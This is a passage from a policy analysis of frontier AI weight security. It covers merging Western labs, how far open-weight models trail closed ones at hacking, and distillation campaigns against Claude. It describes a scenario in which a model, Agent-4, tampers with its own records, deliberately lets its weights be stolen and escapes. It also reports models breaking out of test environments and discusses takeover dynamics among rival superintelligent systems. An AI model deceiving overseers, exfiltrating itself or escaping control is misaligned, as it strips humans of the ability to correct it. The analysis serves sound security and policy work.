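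Weak security also weakens the case against slowing down. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the United States leads China by four to eight months. It also estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if American labs stopped, because much of its progress comes from copying American models and methods. If China can steal whatever the leading labs build, racing ahead may just give it superhuman AI soon after American companies have it. Slowing down while improving security could therefore leave the United States with a larger lead when it matters. This would work only if the American labs slowed down together, which probably requires a law or a binding agreement when there are many labs.

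### One Western project or several

One way to reduce the number of places weights can be stolen from is to merge the labs. Some proposals would combine Western work on AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can) into a single project with close ties to the American government. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a self-described rough research note, compares this with keeping several projects.

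The security argument for a merger is that a single project would have fewer security systems that could fail, more money to spend on them, and access to the government's best protection. But it would also be a more tempting target, and attacks might come before its defences were ready. Some weaknesses grow with the number of people and buildings, so a very large project could be more exposed than several small ones. The government could also provide or require strong security at separate companies.

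Forethought concludes that a merger would make the weights harder to steal but would also make China try harder to steal them. A merger might therefore do more to stop less capable thieves than to stop China. The West's only AGI project would surely be worth one of the few top-priority operations that a leading state can run.

A merger would reduce racing between Western companies, though perhaps not by much. Teams inside the project might still compete, and regulation could limit racing even if the companies stayed separate. Competition can also improve safety, because rivals examine each other's systems and want to look more responsible.

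Merging the American projects could lengthen or shorten the US lead over China. Pooling chips might lengthen it, which would make it easier to slow down at the most dangerous stage. However, China might respond by merging its own companies or blockading Taiwan, and bureaucracy might slow the American project. A government that had justified the merger as necessary to beat China would also find it politically hard to pause.

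Forethought's main objection to a single project is that it would concentrate power. No other Western developer would have the expertise and motive to expose wrongdoing, and the project would not need to sell its best systems to keep up with competitors. A small group could keep the strongest AI for itself, secretly make it loyal to particular people, and in the worst case use it to seize permanent control of the country. The project's founders could build in checks, such as letting many companies adapt and sell its models, but Forethought questions whether anything would stop such a powerful project from ignoring them later.

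On balance, Forethought thinks a merger would probably be bad, but it is very unsure and warns against being confident that one would be good. It leans this way partly because it puts the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI with goals its developers did not intend) below 10%, which is lower than many people's estimates. People who think the risk is much higher have more reason to accept concentrated power in exchange for less racing. Forethought also admits that adequate security might be possible only with a single project.

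Other writers make similar concessions. *AI centralization and the One Ring*, a deliberately one-sided case against a single project, grants that separate developers may find it harder to agree on high safety standards. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* takes seriously the possibility that the first AGI project would grow into a world government, so it prefers a coalition of democracies to a project run by one country. From the open-weight side, Microsoft (2026) published a letter calling a small number of closed models "single points of failure". Microsoft has a commercial interest in the question, but the point is fair, since a flaw or break-in at the only project would affect everyone who relied on it.

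Forethought suggests one intermediate arrangement, in which a central project does only the initial training and safety testing and gives several companies access to models near the frontier to adapt and sell. This would spread power more widely, but it would also bring back much of the security problem if the companies received the weights themselves.

A Western merger would still leave other developers. *Red Lines* (2026), an American assessment of Chinese AI, counts at least seven Chinese developers that release formidable models as open weights. These models would give the public an alternative to the single project, which somewhat weakens the objection about power, but only while they were nearly as capable as the project's internal models. A merger is also not the only way to slow down. In *AI 2040*, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) recommend that the United States and China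 delay superintelligence until 2040, and *AI 2040 is it actually a deal* lists as an advantage of the plan that more companies and countries would have frontier AI.

### Five targets instead of one

To illustrate the security argument, suppose that five labs each face an independent 10% chance of theft in a given year. The chance of at least one theft is 41% (1 − 0.9⁵). If one lab spends heavily and cuts its own risk to 1%, that chance falls only to 35% (1 − 0.9⁴ × 0.99). If all five cut their risk to 5%, it falls to 23% (1 − 0.95⁵).

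By this measure, a single project is safer unless the extra attention raises its risk above 41% a year. But good security at every lab can reduce the risk about as much as a merger. Five labs with a 2% risk each have a combined risk of just under 10%, about the same as one lab at the original level.

Real risks are not independent, because labs buy chips from the same few makers and use much of the same software, so one flaw could expose several of them. In the extreme case, where a flaw exposes either all five labs or none, the chance of any theft in the year is only 10%, but a theft takes all five models. The expected number of stolen models is the same as before, at half a model a year. One theft can also make another less likely, as in *AI 2027*, where the first theft leads the government to tighten security.

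The labs also differ in value as targets. The arithmetic counts the theft of a model that automates research the same as the theft of one that is six months out of date. If only one of the five labs has a model that automates research, the risk of theft from that lab matters far more than the total risk across all five, and cutting that lab's risk from 10% to 1% is very worthwhile.

The most serious problem is that thieves choose whom to attack. Suppose a state attempts one theft a year, always at the lab with the weakest security, and a model from any of five labs would meet its needs. If an attempt has a 10% chance of success at four labs and the fifth has cut that to 1%, the state attacks one of the four. The fifth lab's better security protects its own model, but the state's chance of stealing a frontier model is still 10%. Even if four labs cut their risk to 1%, the state's chance stays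 at 10% until the last one improves.

When many labs have comparable models, minimum security standards for all of them are therefore worth more than perfect security at one. They are also harder to achieve, because the weakest lab may be in a country whose government has no interest in imposing them.

### Losing control with many developers

Every additional developer is another place where someone could build an unsafe system, or from which one could escape. As with theft, the risk grows with the number of developers, and one careless developer may be enough. IFP notes that after OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in July 2026, Anthropic and AISI reported similar but less serious incidents.

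On the other hand, a system that escapes or turns against its developer is more dangerous if no other system is as capable. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that people would probably be safer with many superintelligent systems than with one. If each new system has a 10% chance of sharing human values, a single system in charge would probably not share them, but about a tenth of a large number of systems would, and people might survive as members of a coalition. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein hold this view tentatively, because a long conflict between the systems could kill people who were merely in the way.

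They also set out when the first such system would win outright, which is when it can prepare an attack in less time than the second system's lag plus the time the second needs to prepare a defence. If their example numbers are read as days, a second system that is 60 days behind and needs three days to prepare a defence loses easily to an attack that takes six days to prepare, since 6 is less than 63. If the lag is 15 days and the attack takes 30, the second system has its three-day defence ready by day 18 and almost certainly survives. Closely matched labs have short lags, so a field of them is less likely to end with one system in control.

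Theft also shortens the lag, but a stolen copy makes a poor rival because it has any faults the original had. The 10% example depends on each system being a separate chance of getting the values right. Even separately built models are not fully independent, because labs that use similar training methods may produce systems with similar faults.

Veld's scenario shows both the value and the limits of having rival developers. When evidence grows that Agent-4 is working against its developer, OpenBrain, the government has a competitor's model examine it. Agent-4 has tampered with its own records, and human experts find the results ambiguous, but the President orders OpenBrain to shut it down. The United States can do this because it has another model nearly as good.

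But by then Agent-4 has escaped. It helped run OpenBrain's security and deliberately let a Chinese attempt to steal its weights succeed. In China it allies itself with DeepCent's model, which is built on the stolen Agent-2. It later has its weights posted on public websites and offers its help to governments that have no comparable AI. Those governments have more reason to accept than the United States or China, which would still have a frontier model if they refused.

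## GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3: how soon open models match closed ones

The value of stolen weights depends largely on how soon an equally good open model will be released, because a theft saves the thief only that wait. Several groups measured this lag in 2026, and their results range from about two months to about ten, depending mostly on which skill they tested and how.

### Hacking tests on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro

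The fullest public measurement of the gap in hacking ability is AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026. AISI tested two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai and V4-Pro from DeepSeek. For each, it looked for an earlier closed model with similar results and counted the months between the two releases.

Part of the study used 70 short tasks, each testing a specific skill such as cryptography, attacking a website or working out what a program does without seeing its source code. Eighteen suit a technical person with little security experience, and eight normally require someone with ten years in the field. The models had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai published in June, did about as well at every level of difficulty as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were both four months older. V4-Pro did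 about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

AISI also had the models attack simulated company networks without human help. One network, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and a 32-step attack path, which AISI thinks would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, about where Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older, had stopped. AISI cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks a hacking skill or because it cannot sustain such a long task.

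The headline lag of four to seven months comes from GLM-5.2's results on the tasks and the networks. It understates the lag for V4-Pro, which got less far in The Last Ones than Sonnet 4.5, a model that was seven months older and was not at the frontier for hacking even when it was new.

AISI's internal tests of open models from January to September 2025 had found a lag of six to ten months, so the gap had narrowed. But GLM-5.2 had only caught up with closed models from before April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI warns that its figures do not predict whether open models will repeat those jumps as quickly. The simulated networks are also easier to attack than well-defended real ones, since nobody defends them and there is no penalty for setting off an alarm. But AISI made no special effort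 to bring out the open models' full abilities, so it probably underestimates them slightly.

The open models were much cheaper to run. On tasks that both models in a pair always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17, while V4-Pro cost $0.28 and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, and the real cost of running a downloaded copy may differ. At the advertised prices, an attacker could make about 70 full attacks on the network with V4-Pro ($1.19 each) for the price of one with Opus ($85). The extra attempts may make a slightly weaker model more dangerous than a stronger one.

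### Kimi K3 and the last step of an exploit

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Between those dates, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the model together. CAISI (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models.

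K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs, while the most capable closed models did so in six or seven out of ten. The difference matters less if an attacker can keep trying. If K3's true success rate is one in ten, twelve independent attempts would give a 72% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9¹²). But a single success is weak evidence for that rate, and repeated attempts work only if the victim doesn't notice the failures. CAISI concludes that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself, once someone has given it initial access and told it to attack.

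The clearest gap was in writing exploits, which are programs that turn a software flaw into a working attack. ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. A model earns credit for each stage it reaches, from crashing the program to arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the victim's machine. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. But K3 never reached code execution, while the best models reached it on an average of 20 flaws.

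CAISI switched off the filters around the American models for these tests. This is the right comparison for judging the risk from theft, but it is less suitable for judging what a criminal could do by renting the closed models with their filters on. K3 attempted every attack despite its safeguards, so an open model could be the better hacking tool for that criminal even though it lags on every test of raw ability.

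Any reassurance from K3's failure to reach code execution was brief, because Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August. Z.ai at first gave access only to selected security partners (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026) and held back the weights to complete safety work (Abdullahi, *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*). The delay lasted a few weeks at most. By late September, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) described a released model that could build complete exploits by itself, five months after Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview could. Simple tricks got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of the paper's simulated tests.

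Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) of Epoch AI, an independent group that tracks AI progress, also found GLM-5.3 dangerous. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, they gave the model security fixes that the makers of the Firefox browser had published but not yet sent to users. The model worked out the flaws from the fixes and built attacks that could read a visitor's files as soon as a web page loaded. It did this for six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each.

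How far GLM-5.3 lags behind closed models depends on the test. In Z.ai's own results, which Axios reported, it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known flaws, which would mean no lag on that task, but it did worse than both at writing exploits. Barry puts GLM-5.3's lag at six to seven months on an index that combines several hacking tests. That is the best current figure for hacking in general, and it gives little sign that the narrowing AISI saw in the summer has continued.

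### General measures

Measures of overall ability mostly give a shorter lag. Raschka found that on 3 December Moonshot's newest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. When their weights came out, earlier open models lagged by 71 days (Meta's Llama 3.1 405B), 130 days (DeepSeek-R1) and 95 days (Kimi K3).

K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. The other 29 days of its lag have passed since then. An open model's lag is smallest at release and grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better one. K3.1 Pro's weights came out 100 days after the planned release date for K3's. If the next leading open model takes as long to arrive, K3.1 Pro will be 164 days behind by then, and its lag will have averaged 114 days.

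Epoch AI also found that the best open models lagged closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026, based on its general index, which combines many tests. It says the difference in ability was about as large as that between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *Open-weight models*, a list of the group's findings, gives a lag of three months for October 2025, so the general lag had grown slightly. It also gives a lag of seven months on a test of visual and spatial reasoning that uses photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

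Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses a different method and estimates that open models trail closed ones by about 4.4 months. It uses data from the evaluator METR on the length of tasks, measured in human working time, that models can complete with a 50% success rate. Closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open models could, and the task length closed models could handle was doubling every 5.5 months. At that rate, a 1.74-fold increase takes 4.4 months (5.5 × log₂ 1.74). Mozilla has long campaigned for open software and would presumably welcome a small gap, but its figure is close to Epoch's.

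The trend in the lag is harder to establish than its current size. Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, plotted the lag on Artificial Analysis' main index, where it had been shrinking since mid-2024. A straight line through the points reached zero on 3 December, but Dborin did not take this very seriously and repeated the exercise on all 18 of Artificial Analysis' measures. The average lag was almost flat at just under five months. In coding it had fallen from 15 months to one or two, while on most other measures it had grown moderately. In Raschka's comparison, which dates from the forecast date, the best open model was still three months behind, although on a somewhat different index.

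Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, think that a single trend line is the wrong way to measure how far open models trail closed ones. In their view, a closed lab jumps ahead with each major advance, such as models that reason at length or act as agents, and other labs then work out how it was done and catch up, partly through distillation. Each advance starts a new era, and they find that open models have matched the first closed model of each era in half the time it took in the era before. The average lag can still stay flat, because each new advance reopens the gap. The start of an era matters most for weight security, because a model that has just jumped ahead is the one most worth stealing, and the average lag will underestimate how long outsiders must wait for an open model that matches it.

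Public tests may also make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models* compares 17 tests and finds that open models lag by four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. Developers can train for a public test deliberately, or its questions can leak into the training data. For example, Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding. But in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), it scored 42% on a programming test that CAISI had written and kept private, compared with 61% for Opus 4.8, and CAISI judged it significantly weaker than even the older Opus 4.6.

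### What an average hides

A general index can rate an open model equal to an older closed one even if the open model is much worse at the skill that matters for security. Suppose an index averages four scores, two for mathematics, one for coding and one for writing exploits. A closed model from four months ago scored 95 on both mathematics tests, 65 on coding and 35 on exploits, which averages 72.5. A new open model scores 95 on both mathematics tests, 80 on coding and 20 on exploits, which also averages 72.5. The lag on the index is four months, but the open model is still well short of the older closed one on exploits, because its higher coding score offsets its lower exploit score in the average.

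Something like this probably happened with Kimi K3. Raschka's 95-day lag puts it level with the closed frontier of late April, and GPT-5.5 dates from that month. On ExploitBench, GPT-5.5 scored about 41% in CAISI's July tests and K3 scored 32%. These scores come from separate reports, whose results for GLM-5.2 differ by nearly three points, but the gap between GPT-5.5 and K3 is about nine points. K3 had therefore not caught up with April's closed models at writing exploits.

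Developers have good reason to improve coding first, because customers pay for it. Easy tests also make the gap between models look smaller. In CAISI's assessment, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on a set of mathematics problems and Mythos Preview scored 99.5%, so including that set tends to bring their average scores closer together. Partial credit can also make a model look more capable than it is. K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench but never reached the final stage, in which an attacker gains full control.

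The overall lag can also overstate the lag in a particular ability. CAISI found GLM-5.2 comparable overall to a closed model from December 2025, a lag of six months, but comparable at hacking to one from February 2026, a lag of four months. Estimating how long a dangerous ability will stay scarce therefore requires measuring that ability directly.

None of these studies measures the lag for biological weapons, which worry many governments more than hacking does. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than American models did, but it did not check whether the answers were correct. A general lag of four months is weak evidence of when open models will be able to help with a pathogen.

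### How long stolen weights stay exclusive

A thief has near-exclusive use of a stolen model, shared only with the owner and its customers, from the day it is working until anyone can download an equally good one. Suppose the thief takes the weights on the day the model goes on sale and needs two months to put them to use. If an open model takes 12 months from that day to match the stolen one, the thief has ten months of near-exclusive use, but if it takes four months, the thief has only two. Cutting the lag by two-thirds cuts the thief's gain by four-fifths, because the set-up time stays the same.

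The timing of the theft matters as much. A thief who takes a model three months before its release gains those three months as well. In general, with all times in months,

exclusive use = lag + time between theft and release − set-up time,

where the middle term is negative for a theft after release, and a total below zero counts as zero.

| When the thief takes the weights | 12-month lag | 7-month lag | 4-month lag |
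|---|---|---|---|
| Three months before release | 13 months | 8 months | 5 months |
| On the day of release | 10 months | 5 months | 2 months |
| Two months after release | 8 months | 3 months | None |

At present, the seven-month column is roughly right for hacking and the four-month column for general ability. With a four-month lag, stealing a model that has been on sale for two months gains the thief nothing, while stealing the same model before release gains five months. When lags are short, more of the value of weight security therefore comes from protecting unreleased models. The three-month internal lead is only an illustration, because nobody outside the labs knows how large the lead is.

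Set-up time varies a lot between thieves. A lab that already runs large models might get a stolen one working in days or weeks. If open models lag closed ones by four months, that would nearly double the lab's period of exclusive use. A gang without a cluster of data-centre chips might never get one working.

Months are also an imperfect measure of what a thief gains. On Mozilla's figures, a model 4.4 months ahead can do tasks 1.74 times as long. If progress sped up so that task length doubled every three months, the same lead would mean tasks about 2.8 times as long (2^(4.4/3)). A short lead is worth more when the field moves faster, so a state might still spend a lot to steal a model that is two months ahead.

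### Outlasting the lag

Any one model's weights need protecting only until an equally good open model appears. By then the danger from models this capable may be greater than ever, but a theft adds almost nothing to it. This makes protections that only slow a theft more useful. If a cap on outgoing data stretches a theft over 300 days, open models will probably have caught up before it finishes, unless the thief shortens it with compression of the kind Brown and colleagues demonstrated.

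However, the lab cannot know in advance when an open model will match its own. A lag can be measured only after an open model has caught up, and as of 3 December none had matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Fable 5.2 scored 368 on Raschka's scale, and K3.1 Pro scored 337. If Fable 5.2 starts a new era in the sense that Cloutier and colleagues describe, an open model could take much longer than four months to match it.

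Lasting access to a lab would be worth far more than a single theft. By Raschka's dates, 84 days passed between Anthropic's releases of Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. At that pace, an intruder who stayed for a year would get about four models. If open models match each release four months later and each stolen model takes two months to set up, stealing every model on its release day would give the intruder about eight months of exclusive use over the year, compared with two from a single theft. Stealing each model three months before release would give five months of exclusive use per model. Those periods would overlap, so the intruder would always have a better model than anyone could download.

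When open models soon match closed ones, a lab should worry less about losing one model's weights and more about how the thief got in. Finding and removing intruders then matters more, relative to making a single theft slow and difficult. If a lab learns of a theft six months late, the stolen copy may pose little threat by then, but the thief may still be able to use the same route to steal newer weights.

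### Whether open releases will continue

All of this assumes that companies keep publishing strong models. Most of the strongest published models come from China. If nobody published anything better than K3.1 Pro, the lag would grow from 93 days in December 2026 to 458 days, or about 15 months, a year later.

People have predicted a Chinese clampdown on open-weight models since DeepSeek's success in January 2025, but Chinese labs have kept releasing them, as Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*. The warnings became more concrete in July 2026. China's commerce ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbing foreign access to their most advanced models, according to *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) from CNAS, a security think tank in Washington. The options went as far as barring public release. Mark Witzke, a technology policy researcher,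 told Shen (2026) that China might decide, as the United States had, that models with Mythos-like abilities were too dangerous to release, especially in open form.

On 16 October the ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers the deployment abroad of models containing restricted technology, but not access through websites, apps or APIs. A Chinese company could therefore keep selling foreigners access to a model even if it could no longer give them the model itself. The outright bans look narrower. According to the state-run Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), they would cover the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence, government or critical infrastructure.

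Much of the draft should also reassure open developers. It would exempt technology that is already public and simplify licensing for open-source exports. Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS, in *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, saw a potential shift away from China's long support for open models. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) presents the draft as a show of power, with Beijing leaving the supply open but making clear that it could close it. The second interpretation fits events better so far, since Moonshot published the K3.1 Pro weights on 4 November, during the public consultation.

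China would also lose something by closing its models. Open releases have won Chinese companies users abroad, and Cheung and Wang explain that these releases also help make up for a shortage of computing power and give Chinese chipmakers models to design for. But even without a ban, Chinese companies could release fewer open models for commercial reasons. Training costs are rising, and some labs had begun to keep their newest weights private by April 2026, according to The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*.

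American companies could replace part of the supply of open models. Lambert ranks Meta's Muse Spark Open, released in October, above GLM-5.2 but below GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. Without Muse Spark Open and Reflection's Beam, more than 20 Chinese open models would have been better than the best Western one. Amazon released Ergo in December. Two days later, it was 177 days behind the closed frontier on Raschka's measure, compared with 93 for K3.1 Pro. In the summer, the American government debated banning open weights and decided against it, according to Mozilla.

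If Chinese releases stopped and American ones continued at this level, the lag would grow from about three months to about six. A thief who steals the weights on release day and needs two months to set up would then have four months of exclusive use instead of one. That is still far less than the ten months in the example with a 12-month lag.

American releases may not be a reliable substitute, though. A few days before releasing Muse Spark Open, Meta announced a stronger model, Muse Wonder, and kept it closed. Lambert thinks the open model is probably a version of the older Muse Spark 1.2 with extra safety training. So part of the American lag is a choice. Companies that publish models to compete with free Chinese ones would also have less reason to do so if the Chinese models disappeared. Meta's licence requires large companies to negotiate separate terms, which wouldn't stop a criminal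 but shows that Meta wants to keep some commercial control.

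## The distillation campaigns against Claude: copying a model without stealing it

Distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, may be part of why Chinese open models follow American closed ones so quickly. Even if a lab's weights are never stolen, competitors can buy its model's answers and use them to make a partial copy.

### From teacher to student

Google researchers developed distillation in 2015 for image and speech recognition, according to *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner, 2026). Toner heads CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University. With language models, the developer of a weaker model (the student) writes many tasks that require the skill it wants the student to learn, such as programming, and sends them to a stronger model (the teacher). The developer discards bad answers, such as code that does not run, and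 trains the student to predict the remaining answers word by word. This training adjusts the student's weights until the student tends to answer similar tasks as the teacher would. The developer then tests the student and collects more answers wherever the student is still weak.

In the original form of distillation, the student also learned from the teacher's probabilities. If the teacher gives the next word a 70% chance of being "quick" and a 25% chance of being "fast", a student trained on those figures learns that both words fit. Someone who buys only text sees one word, and would have to repeat the question many times to estimate the odds. A student trained on probabilities minimises −Σ p(w) log q(w), where p and q are the teacher's and student's probabilities for each word w, while a student trained on text minimises −log q(w) for the one word the teacher produced. Text therefore gives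 the developer less information per answer than the weights would, so the developer needs more answers.

The student can also attempt a task several times and have the teacher score each attempt against a list of criteria. Further training then makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. This is a form of reinforcement learning, and it can teach the student to do more than imitate the teacher.

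Companies routinely distil their own models, as Google does to make its cheaper Gemini Flash models. But a student learns only what the answers show. If nobody asks the teacher about Portuguese tax law, the student won't pick up most of the teacher's knowledge of the subject. The student's developer also needs chips, engineers and a capable model to start from. Toner concludes that distillation can speed up or replace some stages of development but cannot steal a model wholesale.

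### Sixteen million exchanges with Claude

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. One of the labs, MiniMax, accounted for nearly four-fifths of the exchanges.

| Lab | Exchanges | What it sought | What led Anthropic to it |
|---|---|---|---|
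| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading for reinforcement learning, censorship-safe answers to political questions | Request data that led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use and work as an agent, coding, data analysis, vision | Request data that matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding as an agent, tool use | Request data, infrastructure, and timing that matched its product plans |

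Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. The labs got it through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the labs' requests with those of other customers. The average over all the accounts was only about 690 exchanges, which a small business could easily send. The pattern across accounts gave the campaigns away. Variations of the same prompt, all aimed at one narrow skill, arrived tens of thousands of times.

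The number of exchanges is a poor guide to what each lab gained. DeepSeek's campaign was by far the smallest, but it had Claude grade answers and write out reasoning that might have led to a finished answer. Such reasoning is valuable training data because it can teach a student model how to approach a problem as well as what to answer.

Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Competitors can therefore start copying a new model almost as soon as it is released, although they still need time to collect its answers and train on them.

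Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's logs, and Anthropic competes with all three labs. But OpenAI and Google reported similar campaigns at about the same time. Google described one with 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to Lawfare. Reuters also reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other records, and found that Chinese organisations were using American models' outputs in increasingly sophisticated ways (AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026)). There is little serious doubt that Chinese labs distil American models, but it is much less clear how much they gain from it.

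### The dispute over Fable and Kimi K3

In April the White House accused organisations based mainly in China of distilling American models on an industrial scale, as Axios reported in *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On 22 July, six days after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop K3 and had built an internal platform for switching between ways of accessing American models. He published no evidence.

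The main objection was about time. Fable had been on public sale since 1 July, only 15 days before the announcement of K3. Braden Hancock, a co-founder of Snorkel AI, said nobody could distil that much data, train a model and release it in two weeks, according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026). (Raschka's dates imply that Anthropic had first released Fable 5 in early June, but officials apparently had it off the market again within days.)

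The objection is strong against the claim that K3 is a copy of Fable, since nobody trains a model of that size from scratch in a fortnight. It is weaker against the claim that Moonshot only used Fable's answers in a last round of training on a nearly finished model, since MiniMax had shown how quickly a lab can switch to distilling a new model. Moonshot could also have been training on the answers of older Claude models for months.

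Even some of Moonshot's American competitors were cautious about claims of distillation. Dean Ball of OpenAI did not think distillation could explain away K3's performance (Uren, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, 2026). OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from OpenAI's (Axios, *White House draws new AI line on China*).

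China's commerce ministry said the accusations lacked "any actual evidence" and did not account for the very short interval between American and Chinese releases. It also accused Washington of a double standard, saying American companies had distilled Chinese models too. CSET, which translated the statement as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, pointed out that the ministry was denying the practice while calling it widespread in both countries.

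In September the NSA, CISA and FBI repeated the charge in more detail. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names six companies and lists the models that several of them used. The agencies state that Moonshot extracted "significant" data from Fable 5 to train K3, but do not say how much or how they know.

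Some of the details are also wrong or odd. The agencies date DeepSeek's use of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but those models came out in August and September 2025. Their list for Moonshot includes one of OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which anyone may download. These problems don't refute the main charge, but they are a reason not to treat a long list as proof. Moonshot very probably trained on Claude's answers over the previous year, but it remains unproven that Fable itself added much to K3.

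### How much of China's progress it explains

The NSA, CISA and FBI call distillation the core of the Chinese companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement". *2028* (May 2026), Anthropic's paper on competition with China, similarly argues that distillation helps Chinese labs stay close to the frontier, along with their talent and loopholes in chip controls. Anthropic thinks the United States could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by closing those loopholes and stopping distillation. It estimated that the American lead in May was at least several months. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the same month that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026).

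Anthropic's forecast combines two measures and gives no separate figure for distillation. If chips account for most of the difference, stopping distillation alone might add only a month or two to the lead. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in measures against cheaper competitors, though that does not make Anthropic wrong.

Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, expects that ending distillation would slow Chinese progress but not stop it. Fedasiuk attributes the efficiency of DeepSeek's R1 mainly to a change in reinforcement learning, and regards Moonshot's work on teams of cooperating agents as the company's own. Toner thinks distillation is unlikely to be the main reason Chinese labs are so close behind.

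Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, argued for this side that if training on a model's answers were enough, any lab could catch up with K3 that way, and this has not happened. So distillation is not sufficient, but it could still save a strong lab a great deal of time. Lambert also expects distillation to matter less as labs rely more on reinforcement learning. That is less convincing, since Anthropic had already seen DeepSeek use Claude as a grader for reinforcement learning.

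The amount of data doesn't settle the question either. If each of the 16.5 million exchanges ran to 2,000 words, they would total 33 billion words, or about 1% of a three-trillion-word training collection. But most of that collection would be ordinary internet text, and a small amount of expert work in the last stages of training can change a model's abilities far more than its size suggests. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* argues for sanctions but acknowledges that outsiders can hardly measure what a campaign contributes.

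The best test would be to cut a lab off and see how far it falls behind, and something like this may have happened to Z.ai. It planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but missed the date. According to The Business Times article *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation. Z.ai still hoped to finish by the end of the year, until new American limits on computing power threatened to push the release into 2027. So the safeguards seem to have delayed Z.ai by weeks, or perhaps a couple of months.

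This is one anonymous account of one model, and Z.ai meanwhile released GLM-5.4, an improvement on an older model. The account fits Fedasiuk's view better than the claim that distillation is the core of everything Chinese labs do. Still, a few weeks is a nontrivial part of a total lag of about four months.

### Defences against distillation

Anthropic runs programs that search customers' requests for patterns typical of distillation and look for groups of accounts acting together. Honest customers can look similar. Suppose a lab has a million honest accounts and 24,000 fraudulent ones, and its detector flags 90% of the fraudulent accounts and 1% of the honest ones. That is 21,600 fraudulent accounts and 10,000 honest ones, so if the lab closes every flagged account, nearly a third of those it closes will be honest. Distillers also come back after being banned, and Just Security reports that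 new accounts replaced banned ones within hours.

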